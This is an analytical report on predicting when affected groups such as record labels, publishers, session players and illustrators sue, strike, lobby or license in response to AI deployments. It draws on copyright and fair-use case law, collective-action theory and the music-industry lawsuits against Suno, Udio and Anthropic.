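# Predicting Which Affected Groups Will Mobilize Against an AI Deployment, and When

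## What is being predicted, and the law that shapes it

Companies release AI systems that compete with people's work, copy it, or alter the places where they live, and the people who lose out respond in very different ways. Some sue or strike within months, some sell licenses, and many do nothing that outsiders can see. Even groups with a stake in the same music recordings have responded differently. In June 2024 the major record labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from written prompts, for copying recordings to train it. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union of the players on many such recordings, sued Universal and Warner, each of which had by then settled with at least one of the AI companies. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union alleges that the labels licensed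 recordings without compensating the musicians, in breach of its collective bargaining agreement.

In early 2024, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that "the music industry" would fight AI without knowing who would be suing whom two years later.

### Four questions in one

An affected group is a set of people or firms that an AI deployment harms or credibly threatens, whether or not they act together. Mobilization is collective or publicly contested action by such a group, such as a lawsuit, a strike, organized lobbying, a boycott or a protest campaign. Predicting mobilization means predicting whether the group will act, how, against whom, and when. The labels and the session players both sued, but they sued different opponents at different times, and the labels relied on copyright while the players relied on a contract.

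The "how" has six broad answers, which are the response types.

| Response type | What it covers | Mobilization? |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | A lawsuit or formal legal threat, from one plaintiff or many | Yes |
| Strike or bargain | A work stoppage, or contract talks in which the parties dispute AI terms | Yes |
| Lobby | Organized pressure on lawmakers, regulators or the public, including protests, boycotts and ballot campaigns | Yes |
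| License | Sale of permission to use the work | No, unless the group must campaign jointly for it |
| Leave or adapt | Members change trade, retrain, cut prices or take up the tool themselves | No |
| No visible action | Nothing that outsiders can observe | No |

Real groups often fit several rows. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over AI memorization of song lyrics. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the suit as a test case meant to get licensing talks moving. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sides with AI developers on copyright, thinks much of the American litigation is also an attempt to gain leverage in settlement talks. If that is even partly right, a suit and a license can be two stages of one response. Forecasters then need to fix a scoring rule in advance, and the simplest is to score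 the first public act.

Predicting when a group will mobilize also requires a rule for which release to count from. The lag is the number of months between a deployment's public release and the group's first collective action. In February 2026 almost 40 British independent publishers, coordinated by their trade guild, sent letters of claim to several leading AI developers, in what Lewis Silkin calls the first coordinated action of its kind by such publishers in the UK. The lag was 39 months counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but it might be a few weeks counted from the latest model of any one recipient.

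### Why the quiet groups have to be counted

Lawsuits are easier to find than cases where a group did nothing. Robertson and Whitford (2026), in *Unclear legal landscape for AI spawns licensing*, put the number of US copyright suits over AI at 100 in early April 2026, after a group of YouTube creators sued Apple, OpenAI and Amazon. That figure measures court activity, but it can't show how likely a group is to sue. It leaves out every group that faced a similar threat and did not sue, and one group can account for several of the suits.

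The missing denominator is the at-risk population, meaning all groups exposed to a threat, including those that never acted. The base rate is the share of them that mobilized. Suppose 50 groups face a threat, ten mobilize, and eight of those ten have a union or trade body. An analyst who looked only at those ten would conclude that organizations drive mobilization. But if 32 of the 40 groups that did not mobilize also have one, then 8 of 40 organized groups acted and 2 of 10 unorganized ones did. Both rates are 20 percent, so having an organization does not help predict mobilization. If only 4 of those 40 have one, the rates are 8 of 12 and 2 of 38, or about 67 percent and 5 percent. The ten groups that mobilized are the same in both scenarios, so the analyst needs data on the other 40 to distinguish them.

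Quiet groups are hard to count, partly because someone has to decide what a group is. Session players, featured singers and songwriters could be one group or three, and the choice changes the base rate. Counts can also go out of date quickly. A list drawn up in January 2026 would have put Britain's independent publishers under "no visible action", and that would have been wrong within weeks. Some publishers that look passive have in fact sold licences privately. Lewis Silkin cites a March 2026 report by the Publishers Association, the UK trade body, which puts the true value of AI licensing at "many multiples of public estimates".

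### The law in brief

Copyright gives the owner of an original text, image or recording the exclusive right to copy it. It protects the particular expression, not facts, ideas or general style. The owner is often not the person who made the work, because employers own what their employees create in their jobs, and labels and publishers usually acquire rights by contract. If a model is trained on years of a worker's output, only the employer may have a copyright claim. Owners of American works must register them with the US Copyright Office before suing. Those who registered in time may seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 per work if the infringer acted willfully. Owners have three years to sue, which most courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have.

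To train a model, a developer first gathers and stores copies of works by scraping websites, scanning purchased books or downloading collections that others have posted. Software then runs through the stored copies many times, adjusting the model's parameters to predict them better. Most suits target the copies made while gathering the works. Plaintiffs may also argue that the model itself contains copies or that its output reproduces protected work, and those claims need different evidence.

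A license is permission to use a work, usually for payment. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Once a judge certifies the class, the result binds every member who does not opt out. A class action can thus combine small claims that no one would bring alone into a very large one.

Labor law and the right of publicity also matter to people who own no copyright. Federal labor law gives employees the right to bargain collectively, with a union negotiating pay and conditions for all the employees it represents. It does not give independent contractors that right, and freelancers who jointly fix their prices risk an antitrust claim. Collective agreements commonly bar strikes while they are in force, so their expiry dates are known triggers, meaning dated events that make action easier or more urgent. The right of publicity, which in the United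 States is mainly state law, lets people control commercial use of their name or likeness and, in many states, their voice. This right initially belongs to the performer, even if someone else owns the recording.

The main defense to a copyright claim over training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative" (whether it adds something with a new purpose or character); the nature of the original; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the original. No formula combines these factors, so outcomes depend on the facts of each case. The federal appeals court that ruled for the copyright owner in the AI case discussed below had earlier left standing a finding that a website posting building codes for free would probably win on fair use.

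### Fair use and AI training in December 2026

The leading American decision, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, concerns a small, defunct company whose search engine answered legal questions in plain language and competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The appeals opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the copying. Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers, so it hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that its editors write above each opinion. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, since the product returned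 only text from public court opinions.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The suit thus removed a competitor more than five years before an appeals court ruled on whether the suit was justified. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first leaned toward Ross on fair use, then reversed himself in February 2025 and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

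On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed. Montgomery-Reeves called the matter "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for protection, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aiming to compete directly. The ruling was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. On December 2 the court declined to rehear the case, and Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. The justices accept only a small fraction of such petitions.

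Before the appeal, EFF wrote that the higher court was unlikely to uphold Bibas. One wrong prediction proves little about legal forecasting, and EFF had a stake in the outcome, but this was a yes-or-no question about a single pending case with a full written record.

The ruling's reach is disputed. It binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while plaintiffs have filed most of the large AI suits in California and New York. Ross's system was also not generative, since it only retrieved existing passages. Developers of generative models have long argued that they study works to create new content, which sounds more transformative than what Ross did. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision itself is wrong because the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect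 wording when an idea can be stated in only a few ways. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the opposite side. Madigan's view has some basis, because Ross lost even though its product never displayed what it had copied, and a music or image generator can compete with its sources at least as directly.

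Trial judges have disagreed about generative models themselves. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, for different reasons, that training language models on books was fair use on the records before them. William Alsup found the training highly transformative. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of market harm, and he wrote that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win.

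Part of the disagreement concerns licensing. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed two markets, one for Westlaw subscriptions and one for licenses to train AI. Bibas accepted the second kind of harm. Alsup and Chhabria rejected it in the book cases. Chhabria found the reasoning circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if training needs permission, which is the point in dispute. Where a court accepts the argument, each license that one owner sells helps the next owner's lawsuit by showing that a market exists.

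### What Bartz v. Anthropic put a price on

The largest payment so far came from a case in which the developer had won on training. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning print copies the company had bought, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies from online "shadow libraries" and keeping them as a permanent collection was not. He then certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in those collections. With a trial on damages approaching, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Statutory damages for the same class could have ranged from about $360 million, at the minimum of $750 a book, to about $72 billion, at the maximum for willful infringement.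 The risk of an award that large explains why a company might settle even after winning on training.

The settlement gave other rights holders a public figure for what a claim might be worth, $3,000 per work. Payment depended on proof of where the copies came from, a certified class, and timely registration by the books' owners, which is one reason seven million files yielded only 480,000 paid works. A photographer with thousands of unregistered pictures, or a translator whose publisher owns the text, cannot expect $3,000 for each work. The settlement also decided no law, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training. Its clearest bearing on timing is that once a court filing or leaked dataset shows that a developer used pirated copies, the owners of registered works in that dataset have a claim with a public figure for its value, and in most courts the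 three-year period for suing begins.

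## Theories of who organizes and who stays quiet

Even when a case like *Bartz* has set a public price for claims, many people with valuable claims never press them, and some groups with weak claims fight hard. Social scientists have offered at least six explanations, based on interests, organization, opportunity, grievance, legal capacity and other people's example. They were mostly writing about riots, civil rights, shipyards and appeals courts, decades before generative AI, so any forecast about AI based on their work is an extrapolation.

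### Interests: five firms and 50,000 freelancers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to pursue it, which is known as the collective action problem. If a lawsuit stops a developer from copying illustrations, every illustrator gains, including those who didn't help pay for it. Each illustrator therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and too few contribute.

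Group size strongly affects who organizes. Suppose an image generator will cost an industry $100 million, and a $2 million campaign has a 30 percent chance of preventing the loss. Assume the chance is proportional to spending, so a $1 million campaign has a 15 percent chance.

| | Five equal firms | 50,000 equal freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per member | $20 million | $2,000 |
| Equal share of the campaign's cost | $400,000 | $40 |
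| What the payer can expect back from that share | $1.2 million | 1.2 cents |

For both groups, a $2 million campaign has an expected return of $30 million, or 15 to 1, but each member receives only a share of it. A firm expects to get back $3 for every $1 it spends, so it has reason to pay even if the other four do not. A freelancer's $40 raises the campaign's chance of success by only 0.0006 percentage points. At this rate of return, contributing is worthwhile for an individual only in groups of fewer than 15 equal members.

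Olson thought large groups could overcome free riding either by compelling payment, as with compulsory union dues, or by offering benefits that only contributors receive, such as insurance or legal advice. Class actions provide a third way, because lawyers advance the costs in return for a share of any award.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to government policy, asking how narrowly its costs and benefits fall. Stakes are concentrated when a few people or firms each stand to lose a lot, and diffuse when many people each stand to lose a little. Wilson expected the concentrated side to organize and the diffuse side to stay quiet unless a political entrepreneur took up its cause. By this reasoning, a large catalog owner will act early against an AI deployment, alone if necessary, while thousands of freelancers with a larger combined loss will do little.

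Diffuse groups do sometimes win, however. Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) describes how scattered consumers have obtained protections that organized industries opposed. Trumbull credits alliances with regulators or businesses that could present their aims as the public interest, which is harder for a narrow industry to do alone. A singer and a record label, for example, might both want a law against cloned voices even if they disagree about who should get the licensing money. Trumbull's cases don't show how often diffuse groups win.

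### Organization: who already has a budget

Sociologists once usually explained protest by discontent. McCarthy and Zald (1977) challenged this in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. They were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement. On this view, grievances explain little about who mobilizes, which depends mainly on who can gather money, labor and organization, often from outside the aggrieved group.

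Their example was Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. The elderly needed money for medical care, but lobbying groups of senior citizens formed only after a bill had reached Congress and the American Medical Association had said older people were not complaining. A lobby created by the AFL-CIO, the national federation of labor unions, organized the seniors.

Two groups of 1,000 illustrators might lose the same income to the same image generator. Members of one group already pay $200 a year to an association, while the other group shares only an online forum. If a test case costs $150,000, the association's board can approve the spending with one vote. The forum's organizers must persuade 750 people to give $200 each, though each of them would be better off letting someone else pay. Both groups face Olson's free-rider problem, but the association solved it years before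 the threat appeared, by getting its members to pay dues.

A forecaster using this theory would list the unions, trade bodies, collecting societies or large firms that existed before the threat and can act for each group's members. The Medicare case suggests also listing outsiders with their own reasons to pay. It also suggests that lobbying may follow a bill instead of producing it, so a quiet group could become active once lawmakers start debating its problem.

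The best-known objection to resource mobilization theory came from Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who argued that poor people have won concessions through disruption, without formal organizations and sometimes despite them. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource Mobilization Theory*, agreed that people can disrupt without a formal organization but argued that having one does not rule out mobilization. McCarthy and Zald also acknowledged that they had relied heavily on American organizations of the left. The theory is also harder to apply to AI because an organization's existence does not show whom it will fight. The American Federation of Musicians, for example, had the resources to sue and used them against record labels.

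### Opportunity: when the odds change

Resources usually change slowly, so they poorly explain why a group acts in one month and not another. Political opportunity theorists look for changes outside the group. McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes the core idea that disadvantaged groups normally lack leverage, and their movements develop when shifting conditions make opponents newly vulnerable or receptive. Political scientist Sidney Tarrow's *Power in Movement* lists several kinds of openings, including new access to decision makers, unstable political alignments, influential allies and splits among elites.

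Court rulings can also create openings. A photo agency might have a claim that would bring $5 million if it won and cost $1 million to litigate. At a 10 percent chance of winning, the expected award is $500,000, so the agency does not sue. If an appeals court then rules for an owner in a similar position, and the agency's lawyers raise their estimate to 40 percent, the expected award becomes $2 million. Suing now makes sense, although the agency's injury has not changed.

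Forecasts based on opportunity measure time from a triggering event, such as a court ruling, rather than from a product's release. One prediction that can already be tested is that the Third Circuit's September 2026 ruling for Thomson Reuters should bring more suits in the states where it binds trial judges, especially from owners whose facts resemble Thomson Reuters'.

McAdam distinguishes openings from threats. Many movements respond to threats, particularly when established communities object to something new nearby. But long-disadvantaged groups face threats daily, and these rarely prompt them to act. If that holds for AI, well-paid professionals may respond to the first sign of harm, whereas low-paid workers may need an opening, such as a sympathetic judge or legislator.

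McAdam also raised the most damaging objection. Researchers who study only movements that happened can nearly always find an opening or a threat beforehand, but of 20 American communities facing risky energy projects, only one produced an opposition movement. The sociologists William Gamson and David Meyer warned in the 1990s that "opportunity" was becoming a sponge that could absorb almost any feature of a movement's surroundings. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance which events will count as openings.

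McAdam's own remedy is to look at how people interpret events. A group must first reach a shared view of a new threat or opportunity, then redirect an existing organization to respond to it. In Montgomery, Alabama, for example, ministers redefined their congregations' Christian duties to include staying off segregated buses. McAdam suspects that the messenger's status matters more than the message, although he calls this informed speculation. A forecaster might check whether a group's established leaders have publicly described an AI deployment as a threat.

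### Grievance and identity: from injury to claim

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide this process of interpretation into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognizing that an experience is an injury, blaming is attributing the injury to someone's fault, and claiming is asking that person or firm for a remedy. A dispute exists once the other side rejects the claim, in whole or in part. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their breathing as a problem.

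Most injuries never lead to a claim, usually because the injured person doesn't notice the harm or doesn't blame anyone for it. Suppose a developer copies the work of 1,000 photographers without permission. If 400 find out, half of those blame the developer, and one in ten of the 200 complains, there will be 20 claims. Publishing a searchable list of the training images might raise the number who know to 800, and at the same later rates the claims would double to 40. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why proof of what a model was trained on can trigger claims. Lost work is harder to recognize as an injury, because a client who stops calling seldom explains why, and the freelancer may blame a slow year.

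Felstiner and colleagues admitted that naming is hard to study, since asking people about symptoms may change what they notice. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* adds that naming, blaming and claiming are not clearly separate stages, and that many injuries that people don't notice can never be recorded. Forecasters can observe claims and sometimes blame, but they will mostly have to guess how many people have not noticed that they were harmed.

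Even an obvious wrong doesn't always provoke resistance. McAdam recounts an experiment by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina, who paid 33 groups of strangers to discuss a gas station owner in a dispute with an oil company. The person in charge grew more and more coercive in seeking statements that favored the company. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. Resistance depended on whether members came to share an injustice frame, an understanding that someone was treating people wrongly and that they themselves should act. McAdam thinks the groups had difficulty largely because, as strangers, they had no prior sense of being a group.

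Psychologists have measured these motives in individuals. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled studies of three of them: perceived injustice, efficacy (the belief that the group can change its situation) and identification with the group. The figures below are correlations with collective action, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

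| Motive | All studies | Occupational groups | Studies measuring behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .46 | .21 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .45 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .37 | .30 |

The first column covers attitudes and intentions as well as behavior, and the drop in the last column is a reason for caution about surveys. Suppose half of a workforce feels a strong sense of injustice and half of the workforce joins a protest. A correlation of .21 means that about 60 percent of the workers who feel this way join, against about 40 percent of the rest. The difference is real, but a union poll showing widespread anger would still be a poor guide to turnout.

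Of the three motives, identity predicts action most reliably when researchers measure behavior. In van Zomeren and colleagues' model, identity leads to action both directly and by strengthening feelings of injustice and efficacy. Injustice and efficacy mattered more where the disadvantage came from a particular event or decision (.41 and .39) than where it was part of the social structure (.28 and .25). Disadvantage from a new AI product looks more like the first kind. The high figures for occupational groups should be treated with some caution, since the gap between them and other groups shrank when the researchers controlled for study method. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later assembled 1,235 effects from 403 samples and added a fourth motive, moral conviction.

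The work above concerns which individuals take part. Management researchers have tried to explain which groups mobilize and when. Mitchell, Agle and Wood ranked stakeholders by how much attention managers should give them, and Rowley and Moldoveanu (2003), in *When will stakeholder groups act?*, asked when those stakeholders would act. They argue, without testing the claims, that interests do not easily lead to action, that groups sometimes act to express who they are, and that overlapping memberships affect what each group does. Illustrators, for example, might protest an image generator that has barely affected their income because they regard it as an insult to their craft.

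Hayibor and Collins (2016), in *Motivators of Mobilization*, tested participants' responses to written scenarios about firms. People who saw a firm's treatment of stakeholders as unfair were more inclined to punish it. Their expectation of success, and their dependence on the firm or its dependence on them, were related to only certain forms of action. This suggests that perceived unfairness may help forecast whether a group reacts, while the choice between a boycott, a lawsuit and a negotiation depends on other things. Responding to a scenario requires no real action, though, so the drop from intentions to behavior in the 2008 data probably applies here too.

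McCarthy and Zald also object that if nearly every group has grievances, grievances cannot distinguish the groups that act from those that don't. Psychological evidence weakens this objection for individuals, since people who feel more wronged do take part more. Whether the objection holds for whole occupations facing AI is still an open question.

### Legal capacity: who can afford to lose a case

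To sue effectively, even an angry and organized group needs an enforceable right, meaning a legal claim it already holds, such as copyright or a contract clause, and the ability to use that right. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes one-shotters, such as accident victims, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, such as insurance companies, who litigate similar cases often. Repeat players have ready access to specialists, spread their risk over many cases, and can pursue a favorable legal rule as well as money.

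The best decision on a claim can therefore depend on how many similar claims its holder has. Say a developer will settle any copyright claim of a certain type for $20,000. A trial costs $50,000 and has a 40 percent chance of success. A win makes every claim of that type worth $60,000, and a loss makes them all worthless. A photographer with one claim would expect $24,000 from a trial, which is less than the trial costs, and should take the settlement. An agency with 100 such claims would get $2 million by settling them all. If it tries one as a test case instead, it can expect $2.35 million after the cost of the trial, so it should sue.

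Galanter's reasoning about who wins lawsuits also bears on who files them. It implies that early AI suits will come from owners of large catalogs with lawyers on staff, and that individual creators will settle, join a class or let a collecting society act for them. Galanter lists holders of performing rights among those whose claims can be too small to justify enforcement, and societies like GEMA pool such claims. Developers are also repeat players. They can settle the cases they expect to lose and appeal those they expect to win, which should tilt the resulting precedents in their favor. Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* fits that pattern, although the size of the possible damages explains it just as well.

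Galanter argued that repeat players, who go to court often, have an advantage over those who rarely do. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, objected that no one had shown that repeat playing matters apart from wealth and power. Experience in court does not help people who face criminal charges again and again. Songer and colleagues had tested Galanter's idea on federal appeals from 1925 to 1988 in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead Over Time?*. The federal government won 51.3 percent of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5 percent, businesses 30.8 percent and individuals 26.1 percent. Lempert pointed out that the advantage belongs mostly to governments, which may win for other reasons, such as appealing only their stronger cases. The gap between businesses and individuals is under five points. In a dispute between a creator and an AI company, a forecaster should probably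 put more weight on money and the strength of the claim than on courtroom experience.

### Thresholds: one person out of ten

Two groups that match on every measure so far can still behave differently, because people watch one another before they commit. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than those with it, because striking alone is a serious risk for someone in a vulnerable job. Freelancers who depend on one or two clients are in a similar position.

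Suppose a studio starts using an image generator, and its ten illustrators consider refusing to work with it. In each version of the group below, only one person differs from the version above it.

| Thresholds of the ten illustrators | Average | How many refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

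In the top row, everyone is waiting for someone else to refuse first. When one person's threshold falls from 1 to 0, that person refuses alone, and the colleague with threshold 1 joins. Two refusals are enough to bring in the next person, and so on until all ten have joined. In the bottom row, the first person refuses, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the protest stops there. Granovetter writes the process as r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. The process settles where F(r) = r.

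These groups would look nearly the same in an opinion survey, so Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does. The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people often misstate their views in public when honesty is risky. If enough people do this, a regime or an employer can look secure until shortly before it faces mass opposition. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

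A group's silence is only weak evidence that it accepts an AI deployment. The people to watch are those who have less to lose by going first, such as famous members or those close to retirement. A public letter matters partly because later signers can see how many people have already signed. Communication can also get a group to act. In the top row, the two illustrators with threshold 1 need only learn about each other. If they agree to refuse together, each has the one companion they need, and the other eight follow. A union's strike vote coordinates members in the same way on a larger scale.

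The usual objection to Granovetter's threshold model is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so almost any outcome fits some set of them. The model also does not explain where people's preferences come from. It is more useful for explaining why forecasts of timing should be wide than for narrowing them.

### Exit and voice: why some sell or leave

People who don't fight a deployment may be leaving instead, which most of these theories treat as inaction. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to decline in a firm, organization or state. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives voice more time to work. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, particularly because those with the best alternatives, who might have led a protest, often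 leave first. An illustrator who can teach for similar pay has little reason to spend two years campaigning against an image generator.

Licensing lets rights holders exit a fight while keeping the asset. Suppose a developer offers an agency $5 million to license its catalog. A suit would cost $4 million and have a 40 percent chance of winning $20 million, so its expected value is $4 million and the agency licenses. If a favorable ruling raises the chance to 60 percent, suing is worth $8 million, but the developer may respond to the ruling by offering $9 million. An opening in the courts can therefore produce more expensive licenses and no new lawsuits, which complicates political opportunity theory's prediction that such openings encourage mobilization. Workers who own no rights can't license, so for them exit usually means changing trades or learning to use the tool.

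When one member sells a license, it also affects the others. If two of Olson's five firms sell licenses and drop out, the other three must each pay about $667,000 toward the $2 million campaign, up from $400,000. They would still get back three dollars for every dollar they spend. The licenses may even help them if their case comes before a judge who counts lost license fees as harm.

Exit can encourage protest instead of quieting a group. Hirschman revisited his theory after emigration and protest reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989. Departures can show the people who remain how bad things have become, and a credible threat to leave can increase a group's bargaining power.

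### What to check first

These explanations can be combined. King (2008), in *A Social Movement Perspective of Stakeholder Collective Action and Influence*, explains campaigns against companies by combining organization, opportunity and the way people frame an issue. But forecasters have limited time, and the evidence they look at first depends on which explanation they start from.

| Explanation | Look at first | Mobilization is more likely when |
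|---|---|---|
| Interests | How the losses divide among members | One member's own stake exceeds the cost of acting |
| Organization | Unions, trade bodies, collecting societies and outside funders | A body with a budget already represents the group |
| Opportunity | Calendar of rulings, bills and contract expiries | A dated event improves the odds of winning |
| Grievance and identity | Whether members know of the harm, blame the deployer and see themselves as a group | Proof of the harm reaches people with a strong shared identity |
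| Legal capacity | Who holds an enforceable right, and how many similar claims they have | One party can pay for a test case and reuse the result |
| Thresholds | Who could afford to act first, and whether members talk to each other | Prominent members commit in public |
| Exit and voice | Offers of licenses, and how easily members can change work | Leaving is costly and no acceptable license is on offer |

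## Music: record labels, publishers and session players

The music industry is a useful test of these explanations because several groups hold different rights in the same songs, and AI music generators began to affect all of them at about the same time. A recorded song has two copyrights. A music publisher usually owns the one in the composition (melody and words) and shares the income with the songwriter. A record label usually owns the one in the recording. Session players, the musicians labels hire for particular recordings, normally own neither copyright and rely on a union contract. Featured performers often don't own their recordings, but they have publicity rights.

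The table lists each group's first lawsuit over a generative AI product and the lag in calendar months.

| Group | First suit | Defendant | Product and release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music publishers | October 2023 | Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | 7 |
| Major labels | June 2024 | Udio | Udio, April 2024 | 2 |
| Major labels | June 2024 | Suno | Suno's web app, December 2023 | 6 |
| GEMA | November 2024 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 24 |
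| GEMA | January 2025 | Suno | Suno's web app | 13 |
| Independent recording artists | June 2025 | Suno and Udio | Suno's web app | 18 |
| American Federation of Musicians | June 2026 | Universal and Warner | Suno's web app | 30 |
| Featured performers | August 2026 | Suno | Suno's web app | 32 |

Counting only lawsuits makes the performers look slower to mobilize than they were. In April 2024, more than 200 musicians signed an open letter from the Artist Rights Alliance, an advocacy group, asking technology companies not to use AI to devalue their work. If such a letter counts as mobilization, the performers acted within four months of Suno's release and before the labels, although they had no lawsuit ready.

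### The labels: sixteen months from lawsuit to license

On June 24, 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), coordinated the cases. ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026) dates Suno's web launch to December 20, 2023. An earlier version had run on the chat platform Discord, so the labels sued Suno at least six months after its first release.

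The labels could not see either company's training data, so they used the output as evidence. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed later in the union's own case, describes one of their examples, in which a prompt for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer-guitarist produced 29 tracks that resembled Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The labels named 560 recordings in the Suno case and warned that machine-made tracks would dilute the royalties paid to human artists.

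No court had ruled on fair use in either case when the labels began to settle. Universal settled with Udio in late October 2025, 16 months after suing, for a payment plus licenses for a new AI music service. It is still suing Suno. Warner settled with Udio in mid-November and with Suno a few days later, and now licenses its recordings to both. As part of the Suno deal, Suno bought Warner's concert-listing service Songkick. Sony has settled with neither company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*, and is still suing both.

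Despite its refusal, Sony is willing to license to some AI companies. In November 2025 all three majors signed with Klay, another AI music company, which had sought licenses before launching. Universal's split position also plausibly has a commercial reason. Udio stopped letting users download their tracks when it signed with Universal, which keeps the output off Spotify and other services where it would compete with Universal's catalog.

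### A second round of suits

Sony sued Udio again in July 2026, over 30,000 tracks according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed the new case after a judge refused to let it expand the original one. The original case is moving slowly. On December 1, 2026, the judge gave Udio until December 18 to hand over a sample of users' prompts and the resulting tracks, after the two sides hired a neutral statistician to help choose the sample. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) counts this as the second extension for the log sample alone, in addition to ten earlier extensions.

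Universal and Sony did much the same to Suno. After gaining access to Suno's training data, they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their 2024 suit. Judge Dennis Saylor refused on August 18, 2026 and suggested a separate, related case. They filed one on September 18 over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The labels also allege that Suno got around the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to stop people from downloading its audio. The law against bypassing such protections is separate from the law against copying, so this claim might survive even if a court decides that training is fair use.

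Suno had released a new model, v6, that same month. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) presented it as the first product of the Warner deal. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony argue v6 still depends indirectly on unlicensed music. In its answer of October 20, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading tool. It pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, the defense that an owner is abusing its copyright. *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) notes that Suno had admitted the downloading before.

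On October 30 Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the first one resolves the fair use question, a possibility Saylor's August order had mentioned. Motions that could decide the first case are due on June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A fair use ruling in that case will therefore probably come more than three years after the labels sued.

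These second suits were easier to predict than the first. A few months earlier, a judge had declined to let music publishers add piracy claims to their suit against Anthropic, and they filed a new case instead. In all three disputes, the plaintiffs found more copying, a judge kept it out of the existing case, and they sued again. Three examples are too few for a base rate, but a forecaster reading Saylor's order in August could reasonably have put the chance of a new suit by the end of the year above 90 percent.

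### Why the labels could act quickly

The labels resemble the five firms in Olson's example. Three companies own most of the commercially important recordings, and each stood to lose enough to justify suing alone. They also routinely register their recordings, so they could sue immediately and seek statutory damages without proving their losses from each copy.

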